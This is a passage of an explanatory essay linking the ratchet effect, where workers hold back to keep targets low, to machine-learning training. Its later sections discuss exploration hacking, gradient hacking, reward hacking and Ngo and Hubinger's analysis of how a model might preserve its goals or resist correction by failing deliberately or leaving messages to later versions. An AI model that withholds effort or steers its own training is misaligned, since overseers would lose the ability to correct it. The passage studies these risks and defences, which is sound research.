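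### Does a lower forecast help?

The evidence on whether bracing makes people feel better is mixed. Golub, Gilbert and Wilson (2009), in *Anticipating One's Troubles*, found no emotional benefit from pessimism in two laboratory experiments and a field study. People felt worse while they expected something bad than while they expected something good. Once the event had happened, their earlier expectations had no measurable effect on how they felt.

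*The costs of optimism and the benefits of pessimism* (2010) reports almost the reverse. Among students with the same exam score, those who had forecast higher scores felt no better just before getting their results and worse afterwards. But the students made their own forecasts, so optimists and pessimists may have differed in other ways that affected their feelings. For example, Carroll and colleagues note that people with low self-esteem lower their forecasts more readily and react more strongly to bad news.

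Kalokerinos and colleagues (2022), in *Ready for the Worst*, note that bracing for the worst consistently makes the wait more unpleasant, but that little research had tested whether it makes a bad result easier to take. They followed 101 first-year students for nine days around the release of their grades, surveying them briefly ten times a day. In the preprint, students who felt worse beforehand reacted more strongly to their grades and felt worse five months later. The study measured feelings rather than forecasts, and anxious students might have reacted strongly in any case. Still, the result does not support the idea that feeling bad in advance reduces later distress.

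A low expectation might not help if people compare the outcome with something else when it arrives. In *On Averting Negative Emotion* (Cho and Cho, 2018), 139 business students chose a satisfactory return, between 0% and 20%, for an imaginary share portfolio. A program then told each student that the portfolio had earned almost exactly the return they had chosen. Students with targets below 10% rated their disappointment at 5.42 out of 9, compared with 3.14 for those with higher targets. When the program reminded students of their targets, the ratings were 3.04 and 2.18.

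Cho and Cho conclude that students with low targets had compared their results with better ones they could imagine. But these students earned less, which could explain their disappointment. Chance could also explain the reminder's effect on the gap between the groups.

These studies provide stronger evidence that people lower their forecasts than that doing so benefits them. In Rutledge and colleagues' gambling experiments, the same result felt better after a lower expectation, but participants got those expectations from the odds shown on screen. People may benefit less when they have to talk themselves into expecting little.

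### Avoiding information

People who enjoy false hopes may want to avoid the truth. Suppose a person in Brunnermeier and Parker's model has an even chance of a prize worth 100 and no decisions to make. While she waits, she is sure that she will win, so her anticipation is worth 100. If someone told her the result at the start, her anticipation would be worth 100 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 50. The prize itself is worth 50 on average in both cases, so the early news only makes her worse off. She also thinks she already knows the result, so even a small inconvenience would stop her from looking for it.

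Gollier and Muermann's model instead predicts that information always has value, even if it can't change a decision, because it lets a person match her expectation more closely to the outcome. She can then enjoy a good result in advance or prepare for a bad one.

People at risk of Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disease, can take a genetic test that shows whether they will develop it. In *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (2013), Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey found that few people took the test before they had symptoms. Untested people were optimistic about their health and made decisions, such as when to retire, as if they didn't have the disease. This fits Brunnermeier and Parker's model well, since the false belief affected what people did as well as what they said, and it is hard to reconcile with a model in which people always want more information.

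People can also avoid information for reasons unrelated to enjoying hope. Brunnermeier and Parker cite work by Juan Carrillo and Thomas Mariotti showing that people whose preferences change over time may choose to stay ignorant.

### Choosing a belief and still holding it

The main objection to both models is that a person who knows she chose a belief because it was pleasant has a reason to doubt it. Brunnermeier and Parker acknowledge that she might question it, but reply that the choice is unconscious, so she doesn't know her beliefs may be biased and can't correct them. They suggest that people start with an optimistic view and examine it more carefully when a mistake would do more harm.

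Brunnermeier and Parker also address the related worry that people with accurate beliefs would drive such optimists out of existence. They answer that their optimists become more realistic as mistakes become more harmful, which makes them harder to exploit than people with a fixed bias. They also cite links between happiness and good health.

The objection is harder for Gollier and Muermann to answer. Their decision maker savours a false expectation but uses the true probabilities to choose a gamble and to judge how disappointed she is likely to be. She therefore needs two sets of beliefs. Gollier and Muermann call this cognitive dissonance but don't explain how she keeps the two apart. Daswani and Leike's permanently pessimistic agent needed a similar separation, because it could act well only if its policy didn't depend on its value estimate.

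Smaller shifts may not require self-deception. Carroll and colleagues argue that a forecast is one point in a range of plausible outcomes. A student who thinks any score from 70 to 83 is possible might predict 78, then sincerely predict 72 just before the results. But if people compare a result with everything they thought possible, as Kőszegi and Rabin assume, predicting a lower score won't protect the student unless low scores also come to seem more likely.

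Some lowered forecasts may not be beliefs. Carroll and colleagues note that people sometimes predict the worst aloud to avoid jinxing the result, without believing what they say. The coffee experiment suggests that many forecasts are sincere, because an innocent explanation for feeling nervous would hardly change the forecast of someone who was only saying a low number for luck. But it also suggests that those students inferred from their nerves that they had done badly, rather than choosing to be pessimistic.

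## Workers and learners whose past results set the next target

Students who lower their forecasts change only their own expectations. At work, someone else often sets the target, based on the worker's past results. If good results raise the next target, a worker can keep it low by doing less than she could. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

Bhaskar (2014) traces the idea to discussions of Soviet planning. When a factory met or exceeded its target, planners raised the target for later years, so the manager had less reason to exceed it. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2010) quotes an American tire-plant worker with a similar experience, from a 1931 book by Stanley Mathewson. Workers in one department had pushed their earnings up to $12 a day, and the company immediately cut the rate. After that they took care not to earn more than $7.

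### What a bonus is worth when the target follows

Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, worked out how a worker should weigh a reward now against tougher targets later. Suppose she earns a bonus b for each unit above her target T and loses b for each unit below it. Each period, the target closes a fraction κ of the gap between itself and her output y:

next T = T + κ(y − T)

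If b is $10 and κ is 0.5, one extra unit earns her $10 today. It also raises her next target by half a unit, the one after by a quarter, and so on, which costs her $5, $2.50, $1.25 and so on. These losses add up to $10, so a worker who cares about later periods as much as the present one gains nothing. With a discount rate r, the extra unit is worth

b − bκ[1/(1 + r) + (1 − κ)/(1 + r)² + …] = b − bκ/(r + κ) = b × r/(r + κ)

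With κ = 0.5 and r = 0.05, this is 0.05/0.55, or about 9% of b. The $10 bonus motivates her as much as a 91-cent bonus with a fixed target would.

| Share of the gap closed each period, κ | Worth of the bonus at r = 0.05 | Worth of the bonus at r = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (fixed target) | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 33% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 50% |
| 1 | 5% | 33% |

If the effort of producing y units costs her y²/20 dollars, each further unit costs about y/10 dollars. She would produce 100 units with a fixed target but only about 9 with κ = 0.5 and r = 0.05.

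The target follows the same rule as the delivery agent's critic, with κ as the learning rate. As with that critic's prediction errors, letting the target fall and then beating it brings no extra bonus overall. She holds back because effort is a burden and the bonus barely makes up for it. If producing more took no effort, she would produce as much as she could, because r/(r + κ) is always above zero.

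That changes if targets rise more easily than they fall. *Target Ambiguity and Ratchet Effect* (Hwang, 2018) cites a 2002 study by Leone and Rock that found this asymmetry in company budgets. Suppose the target rises by half of any surplus but never comes down. A worker who produces one extra unit for one year and then returns to her old output earns $10 once and loses $5 in every later year. At a 5% discount rate, those losses have a present value of $100, so the good year leaves her $90 worse off, even if the extra unit took no effort.

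Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) point out in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* that Weitzman's calculation takes the bonus scheme as given. In their approach, the planner chooses the scheme and revises it after seeing what the firm can do. The problem arises because the planner can't make a binding promise to ignore what it learns.

In Hwang's model, a manager uses past results because she doesn't know what is achievable. She weights the latest result by τ²/(τ² + σ²), where τ² is the variance of her beliefs about the right target and σ² is the variance of the noise in the results. If the two variances are equal, the weight is one half. If σ² is nine times τ², the weight is one tenth and the worker has less reason to hold back.

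### Do people hold back?

Chaudhuri (1998), an early laboratory test described by Charness and colleagues, found little evidence of the ratchet effect. Most workers revealed their ability even when this would count against them, and many employers didn't use the information. In *Gaming against managers in incentive systems* (1999), Cooper, Kagel and colleagues had Chinese students and factory managers play a game between firms and planners. Participants learned only gradually to hold back, and some never did. When the stakes were five times higher, more held back from the start.

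Charness and colleagues simplified the game to make its logic clearer. Participants in France played either firms that rented out a food stand or talented workers who ran one. Computer programs played the less talented workers, who made up two thirds of all workers, and firms couldn't tell the two kinds apart. In the first stage, a talented worker earned 35 by producing a lot and 22.5 by producing little. The firm saw the worker's output, then set a low or high rent for the second stage, which was worth twice as much as the first.

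A talented worker who produced a lot and then faced the high rent earned 35 + 34 = 69, while one who held back and got the low rent earned 22.5 + 70 = 92.5. Given how often firms actually charged the high rent, the average payoff was about 72 for revealing talent and about 88 for hiding it.

| | Talented workers who held back | High rent after high output | High rent after low output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
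| One stage only | 4.3% | none | none |
| Two stages, no competition | 61.1% | 92.5% | 11.9% |
| Two firms for each worker | 0% | 30.0% | 4.7% |
| Two workers for each firm | 11.6% | 93.8% | 46.1% |

Competition removed most of the effect, whether it favored workers or firms. With two firms for each worker, a worker who had revealed her talent could leave if her firm raised the rent, and she had at least one low-rent offer in 174 of 180 cases. With two workers for each firm, a worker had little to gain by holding back, because after seeing low output, firms offered the stand to the other worker first 37% of the time and often charged the high rent anyway.

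Field evidence is less clear. Hwang describes a 2011 study by Bouwens and Kroos, in which retail store managers who had sold well for three quarters eased off in the fourth and then easily met the next year's target. But *The Ratchet Effect*, a study of annual surveys of managers from 2011 to 2019, argues that earlier tests can find a ratchet effect where none exists. A target may rise after a good year because business has improved, in which case it is no harder to meet. The study therefore tested whether good results made later targets feel harder. Targets did rise, but the test rejected the ratchet effect. Senior managers may differ from piece-rate workers here because their companies have other ways to judge and reward them.

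### When a learner is in the worker's position

A policy's baseline also rises with its results, but a learner has the worker's reason to hold back only if it is selected for results across its own updates and has a goal that a lower baseline serves.

Ordinary training doesn't meet the first condition, because an update credits an action only with rewards from the same episode. The worker, by contrast, remembers last year's target and expects to still have the job next year.

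The second condition fails for an agent that maximizes only reward, because a lower baseline gives it no extra reward. An agent that maximizes prediction error is more like the worker, but its objective doesn't penalize effort as hers does, so with a constant learning rate it gains nothing by holding back.

A designer could accidentally put a language model in the worker's position. Suppose the model's reward for each task is its score minus a running average of its past scores, and the average moves a tenth of the way towards each new score. Suppose also that training maximises the model's total reward over many tasks, with a discount factor of 0.99 per task. In Weitzman's terms, κ is 0.1 and r is about 0.01, so an extra point of score is worth only 9% of a point. If the designer also penalises long answers, the model will stop improving an answer once the length penalty for another point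 of score exceeds 0.09 points. Models are usually trained on one task at a time, which avoids the problem because the running average is then held fixed when the reward is maximised.

### An outer loop that rewards patience

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike's 2020 paper on hidden incentives tests whether a training method selects for effects across updates. An agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its reward at the current step but raises the next step's reward by more. Its training objective counts only the current step, so it should always defect. If it learns to cooperate, the training method has revealed an incentive to change the situation it will face later.

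Suppose cooperating lowers an agent's score by 1 point now and raises it by 2 points at the next step. An agent that always cooperates gets 1 point more per step than one that always defects, but it would score higher on any given step by defecting on that step.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many agents side by side and periodically replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. With this loop, agents sometimes learned to cooperate, even though no individual update rewarded cooperation. Agents that happened to cooperate got better results, so the loop copied them more often.

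An agent that holds back to lower its baseline similarly takes a loss now for a benefit after later updates. As in the earlier example of competing delivery agents, an outer loop would favor this only if its scoring included the benefit, for instance by comparing agents on recent improvement instead of total reward.

Q-learning sometimes failed the test even without an outer loop. A likely reason is that agents tend to repeat their actions. In the example above, an agent gets 1 point per step during a long run of cooperation and 0 during a long run of defection. If the agent ignores its previous action when estimating values, cooperation looks better, even though cooperating lowers the immediate reward by a point.

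Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which also uses several agents. Each has its own copy of the environment, and the program moves the agents between copies at every step. When an agent cooperates, another agent benefits, so agents that cooperate no longer do better in the comparison. Agents that had failed the test passed it with context swapping. A program could similarly rotate critics among agents, so that an agent that held back would mostly lower the baselines of others. If the program used the critics only as baselines, the drawback of rotating them would be noisier updates.

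Krueger and colleagues also simulated a recommendation system that could change which users visited and what interested them. With a strong outer loop, the system raised its measured performance partly by changing its users instead of predicting them better. The simulation had no baseline, but the selection worked the same way.

### A model that cares how training changes it

A model could also meet the first condition by itself if it understood its training and cared about how training would change it. It might then want a low baseline because, as described earlier, a low baseline can entrench its present behaviour.

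Evan Hubinger described a general version of this possibility in *Gradient hacking* (2019). He was concerned about a model that had learned a goal different from its designers' and acted in ways that caused gradient descent to preserve that goal, or to hide the evidence of it. In a 2022 essay also called *Gradient hacking*, Richard Ngo defined the term more broadly, as when a model uses information about possible courses of training that the algorithm doesn't use when choosing updates, and so influences its training in the medium term, even if the effects later disappear.

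Ngo later renamed the broad phenomenon "credit hacking" and divided it further. In exploration hacking, a policy avoids actions it knows would earn more reward, so training cannot reinforce them. He now uses "gradient hacking" only for exploiting gradient descent itself.

Exploration hacking, in which a model withholds exploration during reinforcement learning, is the closest parallel to a worker who hides her talent. Advantages compare only what the policy actually did, so if 16 attempts at a problem all score 0.5, every advantage is zero, even if the model could have scored 1. Researchers have shown that language models can withhold exploration in this way.

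But a low baseline makes this strategy fragile. If one of the 16 attempts accidentally scores 1, the group average is 0.53 and that attempt gets an advantage of +0.47. If half of the attempts had scored 1, each would have gotten only +0.25. The more consistently a model holds back, the more strongly training reinforces a lapse. A worker who shows her full ability once may face a higher target, but she can still decide what to do next, whereas a model's lapse makes further lapses more likely.

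Ngo suggests that a policy might also influence which of its actions get credit, if it can identify which one earned the reward and the algorithm can't. He thinks this would be easier with simple methods such as REINFORCE than with methods that use a critic. A critic that correctly predicts each action's effect leaves the policy less to exploit, but the policy can exploit a critic's errors in the ways described earlier.

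### Why steering a gradient is hard

Hubinger's main example is a model that checks whether its goal has changed and fails badly if it has. Any change to the goal would then hurt performance, so gradient descent should leave the goal unchanged, ideally without the model ever having to fail.

In *Thoughts on gradient hacking* (2021), Ngo argues that a model's threat to fail has no effect on training unless the model carries it out. Suppose training is increasing a trait because more of it earns more reward, and the model plans to fail if the trait passes a threshold. Below the threshold, the gradient still points upwards, and because training takes steps of a finite size, the trait eventually crosses the threshold. The model then fails, the next update pushes the trait back down, and the cycle repeats until something else changes. A growing chance of failure has much the same result, because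 the algorithm responds only to the rewards the model actually receives.

The model could instead perform slightly worse as the trait grows. This could hold the trait at the level where the penalty for failing balances the trait's benefit, but only if the model keeps failing. Gradient descent would then tend to weaken either the decision to fail or the ability to notice the change. Ngo thinks a capable and determined model might resist this pressure for a while, since many slightly different versions of it could agree on the same plan.

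Hubinger replied that he was most worried about a model that already performs almost perfectly. Such a model would only have to resist random drift, and small deliberate failures might be enough to do that. Ngo doubted that this case matters much, because advanced systems will face tasks too complex to perform perfectly and developers can keep setting harder ones.

In a small experiment, one commenter on Hubinger's post trained an image classifier to misread one digit and to have zero gradients on the affected images, so that later training wouldn't correct the error. Ordinary training corrected it anyway. He hadn't tried very hard to make it work, and the classifier had no goals or understanding of its training, so the result is weak evidence about a capable model.

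Ngo says steering would be easier if a model could leave messages for later versions of itself to read. A decision to influence training could then outlast the update that would have removed it. Theorists usually assume that everything resets between episodes, which would rule out such messages. A baseline also persists between updates, but it holds only a number, and the policy can change that number only through its own results.

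Ngo is unsure whether gradient hacking is a useful category. His definition would include a model that refuses a rewarding action because it has learned to obey people, even though that model is just acting on its goals. A model with the wrong goals would also benefit from deceiving its developers whether or not they were still training it. Hubinger proposes that developers inspect models throughout training instead of only at the end, so that they can catch deception before a model has had time to hide it.

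### Letting current values judge the next update

Inspection requires tools that can recognise deception. Another defence is to check whether a proposed update would lead to behaviour that the agent would rate as worse by its current values. Everitt, Filan and colleagues argued in 2016 that an agent able to rewrite itself is safe only if it judges changes by its current goals. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) turned this principle into a working training method in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*.

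Their target is reward hacking, where an agent gets more of the measured reward while doing worse at the intended task. The method first trains the agent on a set of experiences that contain no hacking. From these it learns a reward model R, which predicts the reward for each action, and a value estimate Q. When a new experience brings a reward that R didn't predict, the program copies the agent twice. It trains one copy with the new experience and the other without it, for the same number of updates. Then it scores the behaviour of both copies over n steps:

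score = R₀ + γR₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQₙ

R and Q stay frozen at their current settings during the comparison. If the copy trained with the new experience scores lower, the program discards that experience. Otherwise the real agent learns from it.

In one test, an agent earns reward by moving a box up, but a faulty cell at the bottom gives 5 points whenever the agent presses it. An ordinary Q-learner learns to press the cell repeatedly, moving the box down in the process. An agent using the new method predicts that learning from the 5 points would lead to this behavior. It rejects the experience because its current reward model still scores moving the box up higher. In a version of the task where collecting the 5 points doesn't interfere with the box, it accepts the experience.

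Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on four grid worlds and three simulated robots, with ten runs for each. The ordinary learners hacked their rewards. The new method performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. Training on the robot tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. They also tried several variants on the box task:

| Variant | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Compare policies after a single update | Did not reliably prevent hacking |
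| Discard every experience with a surprising reward | Failed to learn the best behaviour |
| Keep rejected experiences but attach a penalty | Less effective than discarding them |
| No initial training on safe experiences | Same as the ordinary learner |

The single-update version failed because one update hardly changes what the agent does. By the time its behaviour changed, the value estimate and the reward model had both learned to rate the faulty cell favourably. The longer forecast reveals the change early enough for the agent to evaluate it using its old values.

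Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the score is always within ε of the true value, the method accepts an experience only if learning from it would make the forecast policy at most 2ε worse. The guarantee covers one decision at a time, so small losses could still add up over many decisions. The experiments also made forecasting easier than it would be in practice, because in all but one environment the program scored the copies using the environment's real rules instead of a learned model.

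The method would probably not stop an agent from steering its baseline, because it protects what the agent values, while the baseline measures how much of that the agent expects to get. Suppose the delivery agent takes the highway to lower its estimate at the fork. The reward model already predicts the rewards along the highway, so the program accepts these trips without checking them. Even if it checked them, copies trained with and without one more highway trip would usually choose the same road and get the same score.

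It also protects whatever values the agent has when the comparisons begin. Opryshko and colleagues warn that a poor starting evaluator can entrench bad preferences. If the reward model already rewards the wrong thing, the program will accept updates that reinforce this error and may reject corrections. A model trying to preserve its own goals would judge updates in much the same way. In this method, however, the designers choose the experiences that shape the initial values, and a program outside the policy makes the comparison.
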